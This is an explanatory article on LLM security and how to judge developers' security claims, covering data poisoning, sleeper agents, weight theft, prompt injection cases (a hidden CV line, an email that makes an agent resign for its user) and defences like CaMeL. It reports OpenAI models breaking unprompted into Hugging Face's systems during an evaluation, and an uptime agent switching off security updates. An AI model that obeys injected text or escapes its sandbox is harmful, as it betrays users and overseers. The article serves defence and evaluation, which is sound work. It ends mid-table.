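# Are large language models built with security in mind? How to judge a model and its developer

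## What the question means and why people disagree about it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies now connect them to mailboxes, browsers, source code and payment systems, so an attacker who can steer a model or steal a copy of it can do harm well outside a chat conversation.

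Some security researchers argue that the frontier developers (companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek that train the most capable general-purpose models) built for capability first and turned to security afterwards. The developers point to their security teams, tests and published commitments. Knowing how a model is built makes the argument easier to follow, because an attacker has something different to gain at each stage.

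### How developers build and use a model

Developers start by collecting enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anybody can publish. This makes it possible to poison the data by planting material that changes how the finished model behaves. In *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) describe how an attacker could hide coded instructions in pages that are easy to scrape, wait for a developer to include them in a training set, and trigger the behaviour later, possibly after years.

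Next, in pretraining, software runs the model over this text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on models that companies keep in-house, a frontier training run cost close to $1 billion in 2025 and needed chips that US export controls aim to keep from rival states. Such a state could find stealing the weights far more attractive than training its own model.

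A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own replies, until it mostly follows instructions and refuses, say, to help build a weapon. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security firm NCC Group, stresses that the result is still a text predictor and that an instruction to it is closer to a suggestion. An attacker at this stage tries to add his own training examples. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned examples could manipulate a model's output, and 2024 work on "sleeper agent" models, which passed safety tests and misbehaved only under a specific condition. In both cases researchers planted the bad material themselves, so the results show that the attack is possible, not that anyone has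 carried it out on a commercial model.

The model then stays inside the company for months while staff measure what it can do, try to break it, and often use it for their own programming. A spy who wants the newest model has to steal it before the public version appears. A saboteur also has an opportunity during these months, because developers are still changing the model frequently.

When they release a model, most frontier developers keep its weights on their own servers and let customers send it text and get text back. Others, including DeepSeek, publish the weights for anyone to download. Some attackers want a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Others want to copy the model through its answers. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) described this copying to a US House subcommittee as "adversarial distillation", in which the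 copier trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and the student gains the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Finally, a developer or customer may connect the model to tools, which makes it an agent that can take actions as well as produce text. The model writes a short structured message with the name of a function and its inputs (send an email, to this address, with this text), and ordinary software around the model carries it out. An attacker wants to use the agent's permissions, usually through prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. This works because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may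 be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

An attack can do more harm when the model has more permissions. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI agents that included a hypothetical but plausible case. In it, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action.

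### Security, safety and the ground they share

Security deals with failures that an adversary is trying to cause. Safety is broader and includes accidents and the model's own bad behaviour. The same guidance illustrates the difference with two examples. In the safety failure, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. Nobody has attacked the system. In the security failure, an agent installs software patches and has write access to every company device. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the evidence.

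Safety and security are hard to separate when the model itself acts like an intruder. In the best-known case, which *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models had no instruction to target the company. Whether this counts as a safety or a security problem matters less than it might seem, because if a model can leave its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) unprompted, an attacker who steers the model may be able to get it out too. OpenAI's response combined safety and security. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists three safeguards that are supposed to back each other up: monitoring, alignment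 (getting a model to behave as intended) and security measures that limit what the model can reach.

### Four ideas from ordinary software

*Secure by design* means that the maker plans for attackers from the first design decision and takes responsibility for security instead of leaving it to the customer. SQL injection shows what this approach can achieve. SQL is the language websites use to query their databases, and early sites pasted whatever a visitor typed straight into a query, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. The lasting fix was a design change, the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database can never execute it. According to David C, the attacks began in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and are now rare, but only after a decade of compromises and leaks.

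Officials hoped AI could avoid a decade like that. In a speech, Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, recalled that the internet's builders had given little thought to security (Cameron, 2023). The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that she also warned against relying on "our ability to retro-fit security". The UK's later code of practice for AI includes a similar principle.

A *threat model* is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. For an online shop, it might list a thief who wants card numbers and can type anything into a form but cannot enter the server room. It might also list a dishonest employee who can enter that room. Without a threat model, "secure" has no definite meaning, because nobody has said which attackers the system should withstand.

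*Least privilege* means giving each person, program or model only the access its task needs. A phone's torch app that can read the owner's contacts breaks this principle. So does the agencies' example of an AI agent, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

*Defence in depth* means using several independent protections, so that the failure of one does not expose everything. For example, an online bank asks for a password, sends a code to the customer's phone, and holds large transfers to new recipients for a day. It is hard to make the protections independent. A second language model guarding the first may fall for the same trick, and Raghavan and Schneier say it doubles the surface open to attack.

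### The charge that security came second

Barath Raghavan, of the University of Southern California and the company Fastly, and Bruce Schneier, of the Harvard Kennedy School, make the most demanding version of the critics' case. They argue that a language model is useful because it treats all its input alike, but that this also makes it vulnerable, because nothing inside the model marks one piece of text as more privileged than another. Patches therefore tend to fail. If the developer puts markers around untrusted text, the attacker includes the same markers, and if the developer trains the model to rank its instructions, the attacker claims the top rank. Further training does not fix the design either, because a backdoor can survive it. They write, "We optimized for capability over verification", and describe integrity as "an architecture you choose" rather than something to add later.

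Schneier had been even blunter in August 2025, when he counted "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" in Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*. David C is more measured but mostly agrees. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

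The charge also has an economic side. AI Frontiers argues that the strongest protection costs more than any single company would willingly pay, and slows a company's research while its rivals press on. Much of the work, such as fixing shared open-source software, benefits competitors as much as the company that does it. A company that waits for a breach before investing may be too late.

This is a serious argument, but it is based on how the technology works. Raghavan and Schneier say only that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". They don't document what any particular developer decided, or when, and the claim that security came second would need that evidence. Their argument is also mostly about hostile input, and is much less relevant to whether a company can stop a thief from copying its model's weights.

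### The developers' reply

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tests an agent that reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI trained a second language model to find weaknesses by attacking the agent. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft, repeating this several times. Seeing the reasoning gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies the company's human testers had missed, and that OpenAI retrained the agent against them and released the new version to all users.

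The company's more recent publications widen the claim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layered protection during research, internal use and public release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, announces that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from within. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that compares its practices with Californian and European rules. In August, it paused one kind of training for two weeks to harden its research systems, and it estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that cared only about capability would hardly do this voluntarily, though the pause came only after the Hugging Face incident.

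Anthropic, by contrast, argued that its guardrails already prevent the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* lists recommendations for the wider industry, drawn from member firms' publications and talks with their security staff. They include simulated break-ins, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and a rule that two administrators must act together on critical operations. However, the recommendations are not evidence that a given firm follows them, and most of what developers offer in this debate is self-reported.

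The two camps agree more than they seem to. OpenAI concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and compares it to scams aimed at people. They disagree about how to respond. OpenAI wants to keep finding attacks and making them harder to carry out while people use the product, whereas Schneier thinks everybody should stop and think hard before deploying agents at all.

### The view that only the whole system can be judged

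Many people who test or regulate these products think both camps focus too much on the model. NCC Group compares the model to an overconfident intern. Training makes an intern harder to fool, but the only sure way to stop a swindler from using the intern to get the company's money is to give the intern no access to it. The firm concludes that a model should be trusted no more than the least trusted text it has read. For example, an agent that summarises public product reviews should have only the powers that a stranger writing a review would have.

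Meserole divides an agent into the model, the harness (the software that runs it), the environment in which it operates, and its tools. The model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, but fixed rules on the environment and the tools, such as a block on sending anything outside the company, can contain the damage. These rules also make the agent less useful, because an agent with less access can do less.

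Test results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 support this view. In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc reports them from the model's February 2026 system card (the developer's published account of a model's tests and risks). With every safeguard on, automated attacks took over an agent operating a computer in 8% of first attempts, and in 50% of cases when the attacker could keep trying. In coding environments the rate was 0%, although attacks other than the ones tested might still work. Because the results differed so much between the two settings, a buyer could learn very little from a single figure for the model.

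The view that security belongs to the whole system can also give developers an excuse to pass the burden to their customers, which secure by design was supposed to prevent. In a brief on agents, the Frontier Model Forum divides the duties among developers, deployers, tool providers and third parties, and acknowledges that developers still have work to do against prompt injection. Often the same company is both developer and deployer. OpenAI supplies both the model and the browser in Atlas, and is responsible for how they fit together.

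### Why one answer will not do

One of OpenAI's own tests of Atlas shows why a plain yes or no is a poor answer. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with hidden instructions to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took the instructions as genuine, and resigned on the user's behalf. To its credit, OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the product.

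That episode has no bearing on whether a thief could copy the model's weights. Protecting weights depends on encryption, staff access and network boundaries. A company may do it very well and still ship an agent that follows instructions from a hostile web page, or the reverse. A "yes" based on the guarded weights would mislead a law firm about to give the agent access to its mailbox. A government worried about espionage would learn nothing useful from a "no" based on the resignation letter.

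## Turning the question into claims that evidence can refute

"Built with security in mind" is too loose to check. It breaks down into six narrower claims about a developer and its products, and evidence could show any of them to be false:

1. The design limits what untrusted text can make the system do.
2. The model resists adaptive attack (attack by someone who knows the defences and adjusts to them) at a published rate.
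3. The developer controls its training data, code and suppliers, and fixes the flaws that people report.
4. The developer protects its model weights against a named class of attacker.
5. The research environment can contain a model that behaves like an attacker.
6. Security can delay or stop a release.

The list excludes "We take security seriously" because no incident or test result could contradict it. Most of the content of the six claims comes from four published guidance documents that government agencies and a standards body wrote between 2023 and 2025. Following them is voluntary, and on several of the claims they don't cover everything a buyer or regulator needs to know.

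### Four published yardsticks

The oldest is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. Developers who follow it write a threat model, restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, vet their suppliers, protect the model from theft, and release it only after security testing. The agencies also want developers to take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain, because those customers rarely have the visibility or expertise to assess the risks themselves. The guidelines apply to every type of AI system, not only frontier models (CISA, 2023).

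The guidelines are not binding. NCSC and CISA committed to reviewing them regularly, and much of their content is now in a UK code and a European standard. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are listed as contributors. Contributing didn't commit these companies to following the guidelines, but they can't easily argue that they didn't know in 2023 what good practice looked like.

Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* commit to a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals. Four are to get more customers using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), reduce default passwords, reduce whole classes of flaw such as SQL injection, and get customers to install security patches. The other three are to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, keep accurate entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, and give customers logs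 that reveal intrusions. These goals are sensible for any software company, but none is specific to AI. A developer could meet all seven and still ship an agent that follows malicious instructions in a web page. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA neither enforces nor verifies it.

Industrial Cyber's *68 software manufacturers commit to CISA’s Secure by Design pledge* lists Google and Microsoft among the first signers. An older version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, with 267 companies, includes Microsoft and Amazon Web Services but not Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. The list had grown to 367 by June 2026, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Bright Defense. Some of the five may have signed since the older version, so a buyer should check the current list.

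Two people who built the pledge and helped lead the Secure by Design initiative, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, also resigned in April 2025, leaving the initiative's future uncertain, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Bridget Bean, then running CISA, replied that the agency's approaches would "evolve" but its commitment to the principles stood, The Record reported. In November 2026 Lord and Zabierek launched their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). The same month, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House's new AI task force did not include CISA. Experts said the group could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators on AI security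 without the agency.

The most detailed criteria come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's general framework for secure software to the building of AI models. It ranks each task as high, medium or low priority, and separates what developers should do from what they should consider. For example, developers should give people and programs only indirect access to model weights, and should consider preventing all human access to them. Booth and colleagues call the document a starting point and not a checklist, so a developer can leave items out and still accurately say that it uses SP 800-218A. The document does not cover deployment or operation.

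Private companies use SP 800-218A voluntarily. NIST wrote it to carry out an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but it seems to remain in place. Digital Policy Alert's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), an entry in a policy tracker, lists it as adopted in July 2024 and records no later change. SP 800-218A has no list of signers, but a buyer can write it into a contract that states who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its share. This is probably the easiest way for a customer to make any of these texts binding.

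The fourth yardstick began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code with 13 principles. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223. After consulting the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, it upgraded the specification to a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI (2026) announced on 14 January. The standard keeps the 13 principles almost word for word. In the UK code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so developers must put every model they release through security testing, but using independent testers is only recommended.

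ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as a support for the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act, particularly for high-risk systems. This is still an ambition, as Estonia's catalogue entry for its edition of the standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A company could try to prove that it conforms by using TS 104 216, a companion document on assessing conformance that ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) cites. Neither ETSI's announcement nor its later article names a frontier developer that has done so.

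### What would count for and against each claim

Anyone judging a model that reads untrusted text should assume it will sometimes obey a hostile instruction and look at how much harm could follow. The UK code requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. NCSC and CISA add that ordinary software may have to act as a fail-safe on the system's actions. A test would provide good evidence for the claim if the model obeyed a planted instruction to send a file outside the company and the software around it still blocked the transfer. It counts heavily against the claim if a hostile email leads to a serious action without anyone's approval, as happened in OpenAI's resignation-letter test with the version of Atlas it attacked. So does a product that ships with broad access switched on and leaves the customer to restrict it.

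A claim that a model resists attack needs a number to be testable, and neither the 2023 guidelines nor the UK code sets a pass mark. Under the code, developers shall ensure that systems withstand adversarial attacks. Taken literally, that is more than OpenAI expects to achieve against prompt injection. It is more realistic to ask developers to publish an attack success rate. The rate supports the claim if the developer also discloses how many attempts the attacker had, what the attacker knew and what counted as success, and if outsiders who put in similar effort get a similar result. If outsiders got a much higher rate, that would refute the claim. A developer that tested only against a fixed list of old attacks has not tested the claim. A high published rate shows that the model is vulnerable, but also that the developer is candid, and customers can at least plan around it.

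The yardsticks cover data, code and suppliers most fully. The UK code requires developers who use public training data to document where it came from and how they obtained it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Their records should include the address of each scraped page and the date, so that when somebody reports a poisoned page, the developer can look up whether it trained on that page. Booth and colleagues add a check on the integrity of training data before use, and digital signatures that let customers detect a tampered model. The pledge's goals on patches and vulnerability reports belong here too.

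A developer supports this claim if it can trace a suspect page or if it publishes dated fixes for flaws that outsiders reported. Being unable to say where its data came from, or leaving a serious report unanswered for months, counts against the claim. The number of flaws a company publishes is weak evidence for or against it. CISA warns that the count may rise in the short term when a company starts reporting more fully.

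For model weights, the UK code has only the phrase "proportionate protections", which is too vague to test unless the attacker is specified. Booth and colleagues suggest more specific measures, including encryption, requiring several people to authorise access, and using computers with no network connection, but they also leave the developer to decide how much is enough. Specifying a class of attacker, for example with one of RAND's security levels, makes the claim that the weights are protected testable. The claim gains support if a hired team with the skills and resources of that class tries to copy the weights and fails, and is refuted if anyone in that class or a weaker one succeeds. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to keep them secret, but it still has to prevent tampering before release. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the integrity of weights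 for all models, but their confidentiality only for closed ones.

The standards are weakest on containment. Booth and colleagues' examples of threats that a developer should include in its threat model include poisoned data, malicious code and theft of the weights, but not a model that tries to leave its test environment. They make it a high priority to separate and protect the environments where developers build models, but only suggest that developers consider isolating those environments from each other "to the extent feasible". The UK code is firmer and requires technical controls to keep development environments separate. These measures mostly protect against people. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, anyone judging a developer also needs to know whether the measures would stop a model.

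A developer could support the containment claim by telling a capable model to escape, giving it plenty of time, and showing that the barriers held and the monitors raised an alarm. If a model gains unplanned access to someone else's systems, that refutes the claim for the environment it was running in. The time staff took to notice is separate evidence about the monitoring.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether security can stop a release, because the important decisions happen in private meetings. NCSC and CISA want developers to release a model only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation. The UK code also requires testing, but has no rule about what happens when a model fails. Booth and colleagues rank leadership's commitment to secure development as a medium priority, below most of the technical tasks. The best evidence would be a launch delayed by a rule that was written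 before the test and named both the result that blocks a release and the person who can enforce it. A company refutes the claim that security can stop its releases if it releases a model after missing its own threshold, or loosens the threshold after seeing the result.

A record with no delays is harder to interpret, since a company that finds its flaws early may never need to delay a release. OpenAI's two-week pause in August is only partly relevant, because it delayed training rather than a release and followed an incident.

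### Four grades of evidence

If a developer offers no evidence for a claim, the judge should mark the claim as unsupported rather than refuted. Any evidence the developer does offer falls into one of four grades, depending on who produced it and how easily someone else could catch an error in it.

*Stated* means that the developer has asserted something and given outsiders nothing to check. When Google joined the pledge, SC Media UK quoted Heather Adkins, a vice president at the company, who said secure by design had been "the cornerstone" of its security work from the beginning. She may well be right, but outsiders can't tell from her statement alone.

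*Documented* means that there is a written record detailed enough for someone to show that it is false, such as a dated policy, a system diagram or a list of data sources. Booth and colleagues call these records artifacts and include attestations of where a training dataset came from. Pledge signers provide some evidence of this kind in CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, where companies describe their own progress and CISA disclaims any endorsement. In its April 2025 report on its security programme, Microsoft said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on high-priority security work for 11 months, according to Bright Defense's summary. An auditor could check that claim, but a buyer would still want to know what the effort achieved.

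*Tested by the developer* covers results like the attack success rates in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Publishing an unflattering number makes the rest of the card somewhat more believable, but Anthropic still chose the attacks, the settings and which results to publish.

*Verified by an outsider* means that somebody who does not answer to the developer did the checking and was free to publish a bad result. For example, the announcement of OpenAI's arrangement with METR and three other assessors is only a statement, but if METR publishes its own finding on whether a particular safeguard held, that gets the top grade. Outside verification is especially useful for the protection of weights, where a developer has good reason to keep the details secret. An assessor with confidential access can confirm that the defences exist without publishing details that would help thieves.

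Each grade applies to one claim about one version of a product. Under the UK code, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again, so an outsider's check of last year's model is weaker evidence about this year's. A check is also weaker evidence if the auditor confirmed only that a security policy exists, because almost any company can write one.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a judge

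An example with invented figures illustrates this last problem. Suppose a judge has to assess one of 200 developers, 100 careful and 100 careless, without knowing which kind it is. The judge starts with a 50% probability that the developer is careful. Suppose also that 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones hold a certificate, while 70% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones would pass an outside test.

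| What the judge learns | Careful developers (of 100) | Careless developers (of 100) | Chance that this developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds the certificate | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| It lacks the certificate | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| It passes the outside test | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| It fails the outside test | 30 | 80 | 27% |

Of the 175 candidates that hold the certificate, 95 are careful, or about 54%. Of the 90 that pass the test, 70 are careful, or about 78%. The judge learns much more from the test, even though a careful developer is less likely to pass it than to hold the certificate.

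The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. Careful developers are about 1.2 times as likely as careless ones to hold the certificate, and 3.5 times as likely to pass the test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the judge's starting odds by that ratio. A more sceptical judge who started at 20% would move to about 23% after seeing the certificate, or 47% after seeing the test result. If every developer held the certificate, the ratio would be one and neither judge's estimate would change, however much work the certificate had taken.

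A company would need eight certificates to match the one test, even if each were independent of the others. If it prepares for all eight with the same policies and paperwork, the later ones add very little.

Lacking the certificate, however, drops the estimate to 20% in the example, lower than failing the test does, because nearly every careful developer has one. A judge should be wary of treating a missing signature on the pledge the same way. Bright Defense points out that some mature vendors may have strong security programmes and never have signed, so a missing signature is weak evidence of carelessness. A signature is also weak evidence of care, because any maker of business software can sign and nobody checks.

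Nobody has measured the real rates for frontier developers, so a judge has to estimate them, mostly by considering how easily a careless developer could have produced the same evidence. It therefore also matters who ran a test. Suppose that careless developers take the invented test three times in private and publish only a pass, while careful ones take it once. If the three attempts are independent, a careless developer's chance of getting at least one pass rises from 20% to about 49%, and a published pass raises the judge's probability that the developer is careful from 50% to only 59%. An outside tester who reports every attempt removes that advantage.

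## Checking how untrusted text is kept from giving orders

A product meets the first of the six claims if its design limits what untrusted text can make the system do. To check this, someone judging the product needs to know what happens to text on its way into the model, because instructions and data stop being separate there.

### How instructions and data end up in one sequence

The recruiter's tool that David C describes combines text from three sources. The company that built it wrote standing instructions, often called the system prompt, which tell the model to score whether each CV meets the job's requirements. The recruiter types a request, such as "Which of these people should we interview?" The third source is the candidate's CV, though it could also be a web page that the tool fetches. The applicant's hidden line is white text on a white background, so the recruiter can't see it,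 but the software that extracts text from the file copies it with everything else.

The software then joins the three texts end to end, usually adding markers that show where each one begins and whether it came from the developer, the user or a document. It splits the result into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a number. The model receives a single list of numbers and uses the whole list to predict each next token.

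Like the hidden line, the markers are tokens that affect the model's predictions. No separate component uses them to block instructions in the CV. If the model ignores the hidden line, it does so because training made an honest score the more likely continuation. Different wording or a longer document might make following the line more likely.

Filtering out suspicious phrases is a weak defence because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Developers also can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender requests.

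### Why the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent

A parameterised query has a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the database works out what the query does before it fills the placeholder. If the visitor types a command to delete the customer table, the database searches for a customer with that name instead of running the command.

A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. In David C's words, inside a model there is only ever "next token". The CV has to influence the next token for the model to score it, and the hidden line influences the next token in the same way.

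He therefore suggests that developers treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead of a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose authority a request carries. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy because he thinks no such fix will remove the risk.

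Since some risk will remain, David C wants developers to make attacks less likely to work and less harmful when they do. To estimate the harm, they should assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. If the recruiter's tool only produces scores, the worst outcome is that an unqualified candidate gets an interview. If it can also send email and open other candidates' files, a stranger might read those files. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model. He also warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

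### What developers do inside the model

The easiest measure is to mark untrusted text more clearly. Developers can put it inside labelled tags, encode it so that it doesn't look like ordinary instructions, or repeat the user's task after it. David C cites work in which Microsoft found that marking makes injection harder. But Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that these methods generally rely on behaviour the model has learned and don't provide hard guarantees.

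Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. Wallace and colleagues proposed the first such training in 2024, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on invented examples of conflicting instructions, using three levels of priority. OpenAI now uses four levels. System messages from OpenAI come first, followed by developer messages from the company building the application, then the user's messages. Tool messages, which contain whatever a web search or other tool returns, come last.

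Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the sources from the highest priority to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that the instructions from source i allow, then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both, so the model should refuse.

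An attacker could steer even a model that followed this rule perfectly. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page where an attacker has written that every summary should end by recommending a certain shop. Read literally, the rule allows the recommendation unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids it.

In practice, models don't follow the rule perfectly. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained a version of the small model GPT-5-Mini against a second model that wrote conflicting messages and revised them based on whether they worked. A short program graded the replies. When human attackers adapted their messages to the model, 88.2% of its replies followed the ranking, up from 63.8% before the training, but nearly one in eight still broke it. The trained model also did slightly worse on ordinary chat questions, where it beat an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

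*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways the ranking can fail. A model can miss the relevant instruction, find both instructions but rank them wrongly, or rank them correctly in its reasoning but still write a reply that breaks the rule.

Some researchers want to change how the model represents text. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists one such method, instructional segment embeddings. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and this method adds numbers that depend on the token's source. Every token of the CV then carries a label, whereas an ordinary marker appears only at the edge of the text. This makes the source clearer, but the model still has to learn what to do with the label, so the method can't guarantee that the model will ignore orders in the CV.

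Two of these methods are clearly in use. Guo and colleagues describe separate roles for different sources of text as a normal feature of modern models. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that the system card for GPT-5 sets out a chain of command among those sources. It also reports that developers typically enforce such a ranking through training, and that recent evaluations of commercial models found it brittle. OpenAI also trains shipped models on attacks, as it did for Atlas. Segment embeddings are best treated as research unless a developer documents that its product uses them.

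All of these methods make the model less likely to follow a hostile instruction. Claim 1 is about what happens when it follows one anyway.

### Fixed rules outside the model

Fixed rules like those Meserole describes, such as a block on sending anything outside the company, work no matter how persuasive the hostile text is. David C thinks developers should concentrate on safeguards like these. He also recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, and it matches NCC Group's advice.

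Applied strictly, this rule would make an email assistant nearly useless, because much of what it reads comes from strangers, who aren't allowed to send mail from the user's account. To avoid this problem, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL in 2025, a design in which one model has the power to act and a different model reads the mail.

### CaMeL on one email task

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design using a short request: find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it in five steps:

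1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, finds Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder with a fixed subject and text to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and picks out the address. Its answer must have the form of an email address.
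4. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model. Because the address came from an untrusted email, the interpreter tags it as untrusted too.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the recipient against the user's policy. If the address is a known and trusted one, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's whole mailbox. The quarantined model may well obey them, but it can't forward anything, and the program has no line that forwards mail. A cleverer attacker would write that Bob has a new address and give the attacker's instead. That could fool the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, which would have the right form. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had already proposed the split between two models,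 but it had no defence against this trick. In CaMeL, the interpreter stops and asks the user to approve. Even if the user approves without looking, the attacker gets only a reminder about a meeting.

More harm is possible if the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's tags record both where a piece of data came from and who may read it. A rule can therefore block a confidential file from being sent to anyone who isn't on the file's list of readers.

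Some attacks remain possible. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, finds that an injection cannot add an action to a fixed plan but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Tags can also miss a leak. If a program sends one message when confidential notes contain a yes and another when they contain a no, anyone who sees the message learns which it was, even though neither message quotes the notes.

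CaMeL also needs people to write its rules and keep them up to date, and users who see too many approval requests start approving everything. CaMeL's designers acknowledge both problems. Willison, who otherwise admires the design, is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with more recent models. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, so that one agent delegates work to several specialised ones. Each model attempted 97 ordinary tasks and, separately, 949 cases with a planted attack. In the columns marked "with CaMeL", each agent ran CaMeL separately.

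| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, with CaMeL | Successful attacks, without CaMeL | Successful attacks, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
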